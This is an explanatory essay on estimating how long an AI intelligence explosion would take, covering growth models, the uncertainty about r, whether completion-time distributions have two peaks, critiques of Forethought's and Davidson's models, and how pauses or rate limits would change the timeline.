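Under the formula, with Chan and colleagues' β of 1.01, a thousandfold gain takes between two and ten years if r is between about 0.75 and 1.20. One of the three 90% intervals they quote for r runs from 0.73 to 2.09. If r follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that matches this interval, it has a 41% chance of falling between 0.75 and 1.20. A completion time of two to ten years therefore doesn't require a coincidence, because the plausible values of r are close to 1.

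According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence into three speeds: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). If "months or years" means one month to ten years, a moderate takeoff has a probability of about 94% in this illustration.

Yudkowsky could object that the illustration assumes a human starting pace, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. If automation immediately made research 1,000 times faster, even steady exponential growth would bring a thousandfold gain in a day or two. But Davidson and Houlden's range for this initial speedup runs continuously from 2 to only 32 times, so it shifts the whole distribution toward shorter times and widens it without leaving a gap in the middle.

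### Chance alone

Even if researchers knew r exactly, they could not know when the next important idea would arrive. Li and colleagues add this randomness to the growth equation. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and the average rate rises as the software gets better. Each improvement multiplies the software level by the same factor. They use Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace, and measure the time until the modeled software level reaches infinity.

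| Size of each improvement | Mean time | 5% to 95% range | Chance of finishing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| A doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Good and bad luck mostly cancel out if progress consists of many small improvements, but if it consists of a few large ones, a long wait for the first can delay everything. When each improvement is a doubling, the completion time at the slow end of the range is about three times that at the fast end.

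All of these distributions have a single peak because the completion time is the sum of many independent waits, each with an exponential distribution. By a standard result in probability theory, such a sum has only one peak, whether time is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis.

This uncertainty also persists as the process continues. With doublings, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, and the 90% range is always 2.1 to 7.1 times. An observer could predict the finishing date to within fewer and fewer months, but the remaining time would stay just as uncertain in percentage terms.

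### Uncertainty about r

Not knowing r spreads the distribution much more. For this calculation, Li and colleagues use the same interval for r as above, 0.73 to 2.09, and leave out chance. They get a 74% probability that r is above 1, in which case the equation reaches infinity. If it does, the median time is 17.3 months. There is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten.

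The chance of taking longer than ten years is roughly half the chance of taking longer than five, and each further doubling of the time roughly halves it again. The time to infinity is inversely proportional to ε, so halving ε doubles the time. Very small positive values of ε are about equally likely, so ε is about half as likely to be between 0 and 0.01 as between 0 and 0.02. For long times, the chance of taking longer than t is therefore roughly proportional to 1/t. It is about 8.7 months divided by t, or about 0.7% for a century.

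The tail is so long that the average completion time is infinite, which Li and colleagues prove even though the process is certain to finish for any r above 1. Times between ten and a hundred years add about 20 months to the average, times between a hundred and a thousand years add another 20 months, and so does every further tenfold range. But the tail falls steadily, so it doesn't form a second peak.

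They call all these numbers illustrations rather than forecasts, and their paper is a preprint. They also took the interval for r from Chan and colleagues without testing it, so any error in it carries over into the calculation.

The next table divides up the probability for the same distribution of r, using either infinity or a thousandfold gain as the finish. The figures are rounded.

| Completion time | Finish at infinity | Finish at a thousandfold gain |
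|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 1 to 2 years | 22% | 27% |
| 2 to 5 years | 17% | 29% |
| 5 to 10 years | 6% | 12% |
| Over 10 years | 5% | 6% |
| Never | 26% | 0% |

The column for infinity looks a little like Yudkowsky's prediction. The process finishes within five years in almost two thirds of cases, finishes later in only about 11%, and never finishes in a quarter. If the finish is instead a thousandfold gain, the cases in which progress slows down also finish, most of them in four to ten years. The distribution then has one peak, at about 15 months on a logarithmic axis.

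A wider range for r does not create a second peak either. Chan and colleagues also quote an interval of 0.38 to 2.71. With that interval, the 90% range for a thousandfold gain is four months to 64 years, but the distribution still has a single, very broad peak.

### Where "never" belongs

The 26% in the last row is the probability of "never", which has no position on the time axis, so it isn't a second peak. It is clearest to report it as a separate probability, next to the distribution of times for the cases that finish. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* similarly uses one part of its model for whether an intelligence explosion happens and another for how fast the takeoff is.

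Mixing finite completion times with cases that never finish can mislead. If a chart ends at fifty years and puts every longer or unfinished run into its last bar, that bar will be tall and look like a peak, but only because of where the chart ends. The median also depends on how unfinished cases are treated. In Li and colleagues' illustration, it is 17 months among only the cases that reach infinity, and 27 months if "never" counts as longer than any date.

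The probability of "never" also depends heavily on what counts as completion. If every improvement takes three months to reach the AI researchers, the growth equation can't reach infinity, so the probability of "never" rises from 26% to 100%. But a thousandfold gain still takes only about 33 months with Chan and colleagues' exponents. Any physical limit on software also rules out reaching infinity, because r must eventually fall below 1.

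A finite goal can also be impossible to reach. If the best possible software is only 100 times better than the starting software, a thousandfold gain will never happen on fixed hardware. This differs from a simulation in which the gain would take 500 years, because more chips can shorten the 500 years but can't raise the limit on software.

### Uncertainty about which model is right

Two peaks are much more likely if a forecaster is unsure which of two models is right and the models give very different answers. If the models have equal weights and widths, their medians must be more than two standard deviations apart to produce two peaks, as with pooled opinions. If each model's standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, the medians must differ by more than a factor of ten.

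If the medians differ by just over a factor of ten, the dip between the peaks is too shallow to notice. The medians have to differ by a factor of almost 50 for the lowest point of the dip to be half as high as the peaks. The gap has to be larger still if the forecaster thinks one model is much more likely than the other.

The table applies the test to four pairs of assumptions, treating the two in each pair as equally likely. The first three pairs use Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace, with a thousandfold gain as the finish.

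| Pair of assumptions | Medians | Ratio | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments don't limit research, or they limit it completely; fixed hardware | 15.5 months and 570 years | 440 | Two |
| The same pair, with hardware doubling every year | 10 months and 6.5 years | 8 | One |
| Improvements reach the AI researchers at once, or after three months | 15.5 and 33 months | 2 | One |
| Ten generations of one day each, or of three months each | 10 days and 30 months | 90 | Two |

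#### Experiments

The best argument for a bimodal distribution is the disagreement about experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, were 2.58 and about zero. A forecaster who assumes fixed hardware and treats the extremes in the first row as the only two possibilities should expect one peak at a year or two and another several centuries later. The lowest point between them would be about 6% as high as the peaks.

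But σ could also lie between these extremes. The next table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take on fixed hardware if labour and computing power for experiments have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| Experiments not needed | 15.5 months |
| 2 | 45 months |
| 1 | 13 years |
| 0.9 | 22 years |
| 0.5 | 220 years |
| 0 | 570 years |

Values of σ near 1 fill much of the gap between the extremes. Forethought's simulations assume a σ of exactly 1, and one of Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimates was 0.89. A forecaster who considers this whole range plausible has much less reason to expect two peaks than one who considers only the extremes plausible.

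Growth in hardware can also move the late peak earlier. If the number of chips doubles every year and the company uses the extra ones to run more experiments of the same size, it can get a thousandfold gain in about six and a half years even if σ is zero. That is close enough to the fast case for the two peaks to merge. If the company instead uses the extra chips for larger and larger training runs, and useful experiments have to be almost as large, the slow case still takes centuries.

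#### Generation times

The generation time could also give the distribution two peaks. A forecaster might think AI systems will either rewrite their own software every day or need a new three-month training run for every round. If ten rounds are enough, the process would take either ten days or 30 months.

Adding a third possible round length can be enough to merge the two peaks. Suppose rounds of one day, ten days and three months are equally likely. Ten of the ten-day rounds take 100 days, and the mixture of all three possibilities has a single broad peak. Companies already improve their models in several ways, from quick changes to a model's tools to new training runs, so intermediate round lengths are hard to rule out. Rounds may also change in length within one process, which would further blur the difference between fast and slow processes.

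### The choice of axis

Under the first pair of assumptions about experiments, the late peak almost disappears on a linear axis. If the vertical axis shows probability per month, the early peak is about 440 times higher, because the late peak spreads the same amount of probability over centuries instead of months.

Both pictures are correct. The logarithmic axis shows orders of magnitude, such as whether the process is more likely to take about a year, about ten years or about a hundred, while the linear axis shows which particular month or year is the most likely. Yudkowsky's claim concerns orders of magnitude, so the test for two peaks above uses the logarithmic axis, which is the fairest way to test it.

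### Do published simulations show two peaks?

Davidson's 2023 results seem to have a single peak. On a logarithmic scale, a bell curve has its median midway between the 1st and 99th percentiles. His simulation's median of 2.9 years is close to that midpoint, at about ten times the 1st percentile (0.3 years) and about a tenth of the 99th (28 years). A bell curve with these values would have an 80% interval from 0.8 to about 10 years, compared with the 0.8 to 12.5 years he reported. His simulation lets hardware grow, which should make a late peak less likely.

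Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation for *AI 2027* gives a much more lopsided range. The median time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence is 13 months. The 10th percentile is three months, about a quarter of the median, while the 90th is over 70 years, at least 65 times the median. The slowest results come from simulations in which software progress nearly stops on fixed hardware, so one would most expect a second peak here. But a single peak with a long tail could produce the same three percentiles.

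The AI Futures Project's later model gives a 26% probability of completion within one year and 43% within three. More than half of the distribution therefore lies after the third year, and the published probabilities don't show its shape there.

Forethought's figures also don't show how the slow runs are distributed. Three years' worth of progress takes less than four months in 41% of the simulations, between four months and a year in 16%, and longer than a year in 43%. That last group could include times from 13 months to more than 600 years, since progress can take that long when r is low. A histogram of all the runs on a logarithmic axis, with those that never finish counted separately, would show whether the slow ones form a second peak.

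## What are the main objections to making such estimates?

Even a complete histogram of simulated runs shows only what follows from the modellers' assumptions. Some critics doubt that anyone knows enough to choose those assumptions, and others doubt that the quantities in the equations can be measured.

### Guesses that look like evidence

After Davidson posted the Forethought paper on LessWrong, a critic there objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The dispute was mostly about the limit on software efficiency, which Forethought puts 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of human learning. Part of this gap comes from better data, which Forethought says could make learning more efficient by "at least 3x and plausibly 300x". The critic asked why the figure couldn't be 3,000 or 3 million. Known physical limits, such as the minimum energy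 needed to erase a bit of information, hardly narrow the range.

Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about how AI might learn more efficiently than the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. One reviewer pointed out that more fundamental improvements were also possible, so Davidson added a factor of 3 to 30 for those. He conceded that this factor was "especially ungrounded" and that his simulation understated the uncertainty. A wider range would give more probability to very large explosions.

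Another reader explained that multiplying all the low guesses gave 4 orders of magnitude and multiplying all the high ones gave 12, which the paper cut to 10 because some gains might have been counted twice. This method can make the range too wide even if each guess is too narrow, and there is no reason to expect the two mistakes to cancel out. Suppose there are four possible gains, each with an 80% interval from 3-fold to 300-fold. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range of eight orders of magnitude. But if the errors are independent, all four gains are unlikely to be near the top of their ranges at once, and the 80% interval for the total covers only four orders of magnitude.

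Davidson's main defence was that a model lets other people see and change the guesses behind an estimate. Someone who just says "about a year" is also implicitly guessing how quickly ideas get harder to find, but nobody can check that guess. The code for Davidson's feedback loop is only four lines long, and anyone can run it with different inputs. He said the model also helped him understand what his own guesses implied.

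One commenter thought a rough guess might be better, because there is no point in calculating the area of a square to ten digits if its side is known only to within 10%. This would be a good objection to a single precise answer, but a Monte Carlo simulation gives a range of results that reflects the uncertainty in its inputs, and Davidson had rounded his main results to one significant figure.

The critic's objection to the ceiling is serious for estimates of how far an explosion would go, but much less so for estimates of how soon it would produce its first large gains. With the other inputs at their medians, raising the ceiling from 16 to 30 orders of magnitude shortens the time for three years' worth of progress only from about seven months to six and a half, but it shortens the time for ten years' worth from about 21 years to 19 months.

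The critic also complained that half of the inputs to the speed-up estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. This matters more for the duration estimate, which depends heavily on the initial speed-up.

Davidson was more sympathetic to the worry that casual readers would mistake a formal presentation for strong evidence. He had described the paper as showing "exactly" how big the explosion would be, and he removed that word. He also warned that the estimate of the ceiling "involves a fair amount of guesswork". His defence justifies building the model, but the 57% chance of three years' progress in one year is still not a measured frequency. Better evidence could improve some of the inputs, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues. The ceiling will probably remain a guess for much longer, since nobody can measure the limits of software that doesn't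 exist yet.

### What does a doubling of software mean?

The growth equation represents the quality of software as a single number, A. But software can improve by doing the same tasks with less computing power or by doing tasks that earlier software couldn't do. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to weigh these two kinds of improvement against each other when measuring A.

The same difficulty arises with software outside AI. Between about 1970 and 2001, better compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, made a typical scientific program run about eight times faster. On some physics problems, a newer program with better algorithms could be about a thousand times faster than an old one. Both figures measure software progress on fixed hardware, but the first is for the same program compiled differently, while the second is for different programs that solve the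 same problem.

If progress in language models is measured by how fast the price of a given level of performance falls, one year could count as about three doublings or almost ten, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that no earlier system could do at any price, because there is no earlier price to compare with.

The choice of scale for A doesn't affect the dates on which AI systems arrive. Replacing A with its square, for example, would only turn every doubling into a quadrupling. The dates do depend on how much more research a better system can do. The standard model assumes that doubling A doubles the effective workforce. The table shows what happens if it doesn't, using Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace.

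| Effect of doubling A on the effective workforce | Time to a thousandfold gain in A |
|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 1.4 | 13 years |
| Multiplies it by 2 | 15.5 months |
| Multiplies it by 4 | 3.6 months |

The objection is largely right, because nobody has measured this effect for AI that does all of the research. Researchers could begin to measure it by giving an old system and a new one the same open-ended research problem, then adding copies of the old system until together they made as much progress as one copy of the new one. If no number of copies were enough, the new system's advantage could not be expressed as extra workers.

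Another solution is to replace A with milestones that people could recognise, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did for *AI 2027*. But they had to guess how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, and one of their ranges reached a million years.

Another objection is that economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year. At 1.41% a year, American productivity takes about 50 years to double. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, about 130 times faster.

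Fast growth alone may not be a reason to distrust the equation. The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year for decades, and Ho and Whitfill applied the equation to AI software, which has improved even faster. But the number of researchers did not suddenly grow a thousandfold in either case. An estimate that begins at the current pace and lets the workforce grow gradually is better supported than one that adds millions of AI researchers on the first day.

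### Three months, two centuries or three million years

Small changes in the assumptions can change the answer enormously. For example, an amateur forecaster posted an estimate on LessWrong in early 2026 and then corrected it.

The forecast is that by 2033 an AI system will be able to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without human help. The author treats one such paper as the smallest significant improvement to an AI system. Since the experiments for a paper typically take about a week, the AI would start by producing one paper a week.

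The original version then assumes that the AI's weekly output starts at one paper and doubles every week. By the twelfth or thirteenth week, the AI produces about as many papers in a week as a whole conference publishes. The author concluded that the takeoff would take months.

The weekly doubling was a mistake, because it assumed that one paper, which takes a week, makes the AI twice as good. A correction dated 1 February bases the doubling time on human research instead. People publish about 20,000 papers a year at the main AI conferences, and the forecast assumes that AI ability doubles every six months, so a doubling takes about 10,000 papers.

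The correction gives two answers, depending on how much each paper improves AI. If each paper adds a fixed amount of ability, which will have doubled 14 times by 2033, the next doubling will take 16,384 times as many papers as the first. If each paper improves AI by the same percentage, a doubling will still take 10,000 papers.

| Calculation | Papers needed for the AI's first doubling | Time at one paper a week |
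|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 week |
| Each paper adds a fixed amount | 164 million | 3 million years |
| Each paper adds a fixed percentage | 10,000 | 190 years |

The author rounds the last figure to 100 years and calls it more realistic than a million.

The forecast depends mostly on the number of papers per doubling, but it also leaves out the number of AI researchers. If a company could run 1,000 of them, with enough chips for all their experiments, they could write 10,000 papers in ten weeks, while a single AI would need 190 years. The author mentions computing power as a possible limit but never says how much of it the AI has.

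People would presumably also keep doing research. If they published 20,000 papers a year and one AI added 52, AI would still improve at about its old pace, doubling roughly every six months. The doubling time would be 190 years only if everyone else stopped doing research.

The predicted start in 2033 also depends heavily on the assumption that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every six months. Chan and colleagues note that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI could do tasks that take human experts several months.

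Some answers from such calculations can be rejected. In this example, the original calculation fails because a typical conference paper doesn't come close to doubling the ability of AI systems, and the author could find the mistake because the steps were written down. The objection that such calculations can produce any answer is much stronger where evidence can't yet rule out either assumption. For instance, a thousandfold gain would take 15.5 months if AI researchers can do without large experiments, and more than 500 years if they can't. A modeller can still give a duration for each case, but a single figure would hide the disagreement.

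### A gradual start and slow feedback

Newman, a software engineer, doubts that there will be an explosion whose length could be estimated. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), he points out that feedback loops are common and usually level off. If a company spends $10 million a year making widgets, and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year and takes more than 16 years to recover the money. Reinvesting the savings is a feedback loop, but it won't produce runaway growth.

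The probability models already include this case, in which r is below 1. His argument about timing is harder to fit into them. He expects AI to reach human level at different parts of AI research at different times, which would spread out the effects. He roughly estimates that automating half of the tasks is like doubling the number of researchers, automating 90% is like having ten times as many, and automating all of them might be like having about a hundred times as many.

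Even these gains depend on people moving smoothly to the remaining tasks. In the comments under his post, Newman suggests that only senior researchers may be able to do those tasks. He also worries that people who stop doing the basic work will slowly lose their understanding of the field.

If AI takes over research gradually, the completion time depends heavily on which date counts as the start. Suppose AI can do half of the research tasks in January 2028, 90% of them in January 2030 and all of them in January 2031, and superintelligence follows six months later. The completion time is then 42, 18 or six months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely, and leave a definition to future work.

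Modellers can largely deal with this objection by giving durations from more than one starting point. Davidson's 2023 report already models partial automation, beginning when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks. It is harder to establish when a real company has reached a given percentage, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks.

Newman also expects progress to become harder near human level, because text written by people can't teach an AI to do much better than people. A commenter who said he worked at OpenAI replied that mathematicians learn from one another's proofs, and that a large community of AIs could create its own training data in the same way. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. But recent developments support the commenter in mathematics and programming, where models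 now learn from their own attempts because a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right.

Slow feedback from the physical world is a serious objection to short estimates of how long AI will take to surpass the best people at every cognitive task. In biology, for example, checking an answer may require a slow experiment. If an AI needed five rounds of laboratory work to surpass the best biologists, and each round took three months, it would need at least 15 months, however fast it could think. The *AI 2027* median for getting from a superhuman coder to an AI that surpasses the best people at every cognitive task is 13 months. The objection has less force when the estimate is for a certain gain in AI software, since most experiments in AI research run on computers.

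Newman didn't claim to know how fast the process would go. He could imagine AI doubling the pace of progress for several years, or merely keeping progress from slowing down. He thought a rapid acceleration within months or years was conceivable once AI was clearly better than typical researchers at the leading companies.

He suggested several signs to watch for, and some have since appeared. AI now does much more than routine coding, the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen quickly, and training in some fields relies less on human data. He considered rapid progress without ever-larger spending on research the most important sign, but this is hard to test while AI companies keep spending more on computing power.

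### What if people intervene?

Most of these models leave out attempts to slow the process down. Forethought assumes that nobody pauses to understand what is happening, make the AI safe or assess legal risks. The commenter from OpenAI interpreted Davidson's 2023 model as an estimate of how fast companies could go if they raced one another. He expected the main limit on speed to be people deliberately going slower than they could.

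Governments could also slow the process. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider allowing development to continue only if safety measures are adequate, and that they prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres.

A model of the technology estimates how long the process would take if nobody held it back. The expected duration also depends on the chance of a pause. Suppose the process would take one year without a pause, but there is a 20% chance that governments will halt it for five years. The expected duration is then two years, although the median is still one.

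The effect of a pause also depends on what happens during it. Suppose research speed grows with the square root of the available hardware, and the company doubles its hardware every year. Ignoring feedback from software, a process that would take a year if started today would take about nine months if started a year from now, so a one-year pause would delay the finish by about nine months.

Competition can reduce the delay further. If the leading company stops for six months while a rival three months behind continues at the same pace, the rival finishes only three months later than the leader would have. A pause by all the main companies has a much larger effect, but it requires them to agree or a government to force them.

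People can also speed the process up. A company that sees its AI improving quickly may move chips from serving customers to research, or raise money to buy more. Forethought's estimates also leave this out because they assume a fixed supply of hardware. The process could therefore take less calendar time than they suggest, even though they include no pauses.

People might intervene to slow recursive self-improvement, which is a good reason not to treat an estimate of how long it would take without intervention as a forecast of how long it will take. But anyone deciding whether to intervene needs that estimate, because it shows how little time they might have to act. If it persuades people to slow down, the process will take longer than estimated, but that won't prove the estimate wrong.

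Chan and colleagues also raise the option of limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. For example, at their starting pace, a rule that allowed software to double at most once every three months would lengthen the time needed for a thousandfold gain from 15.5 months to about 31. The later doublings would each take three months, even if the AI researchers could complete them faster. To enforce such a rule, regulators would need an agreed way to tell when software had doubled.
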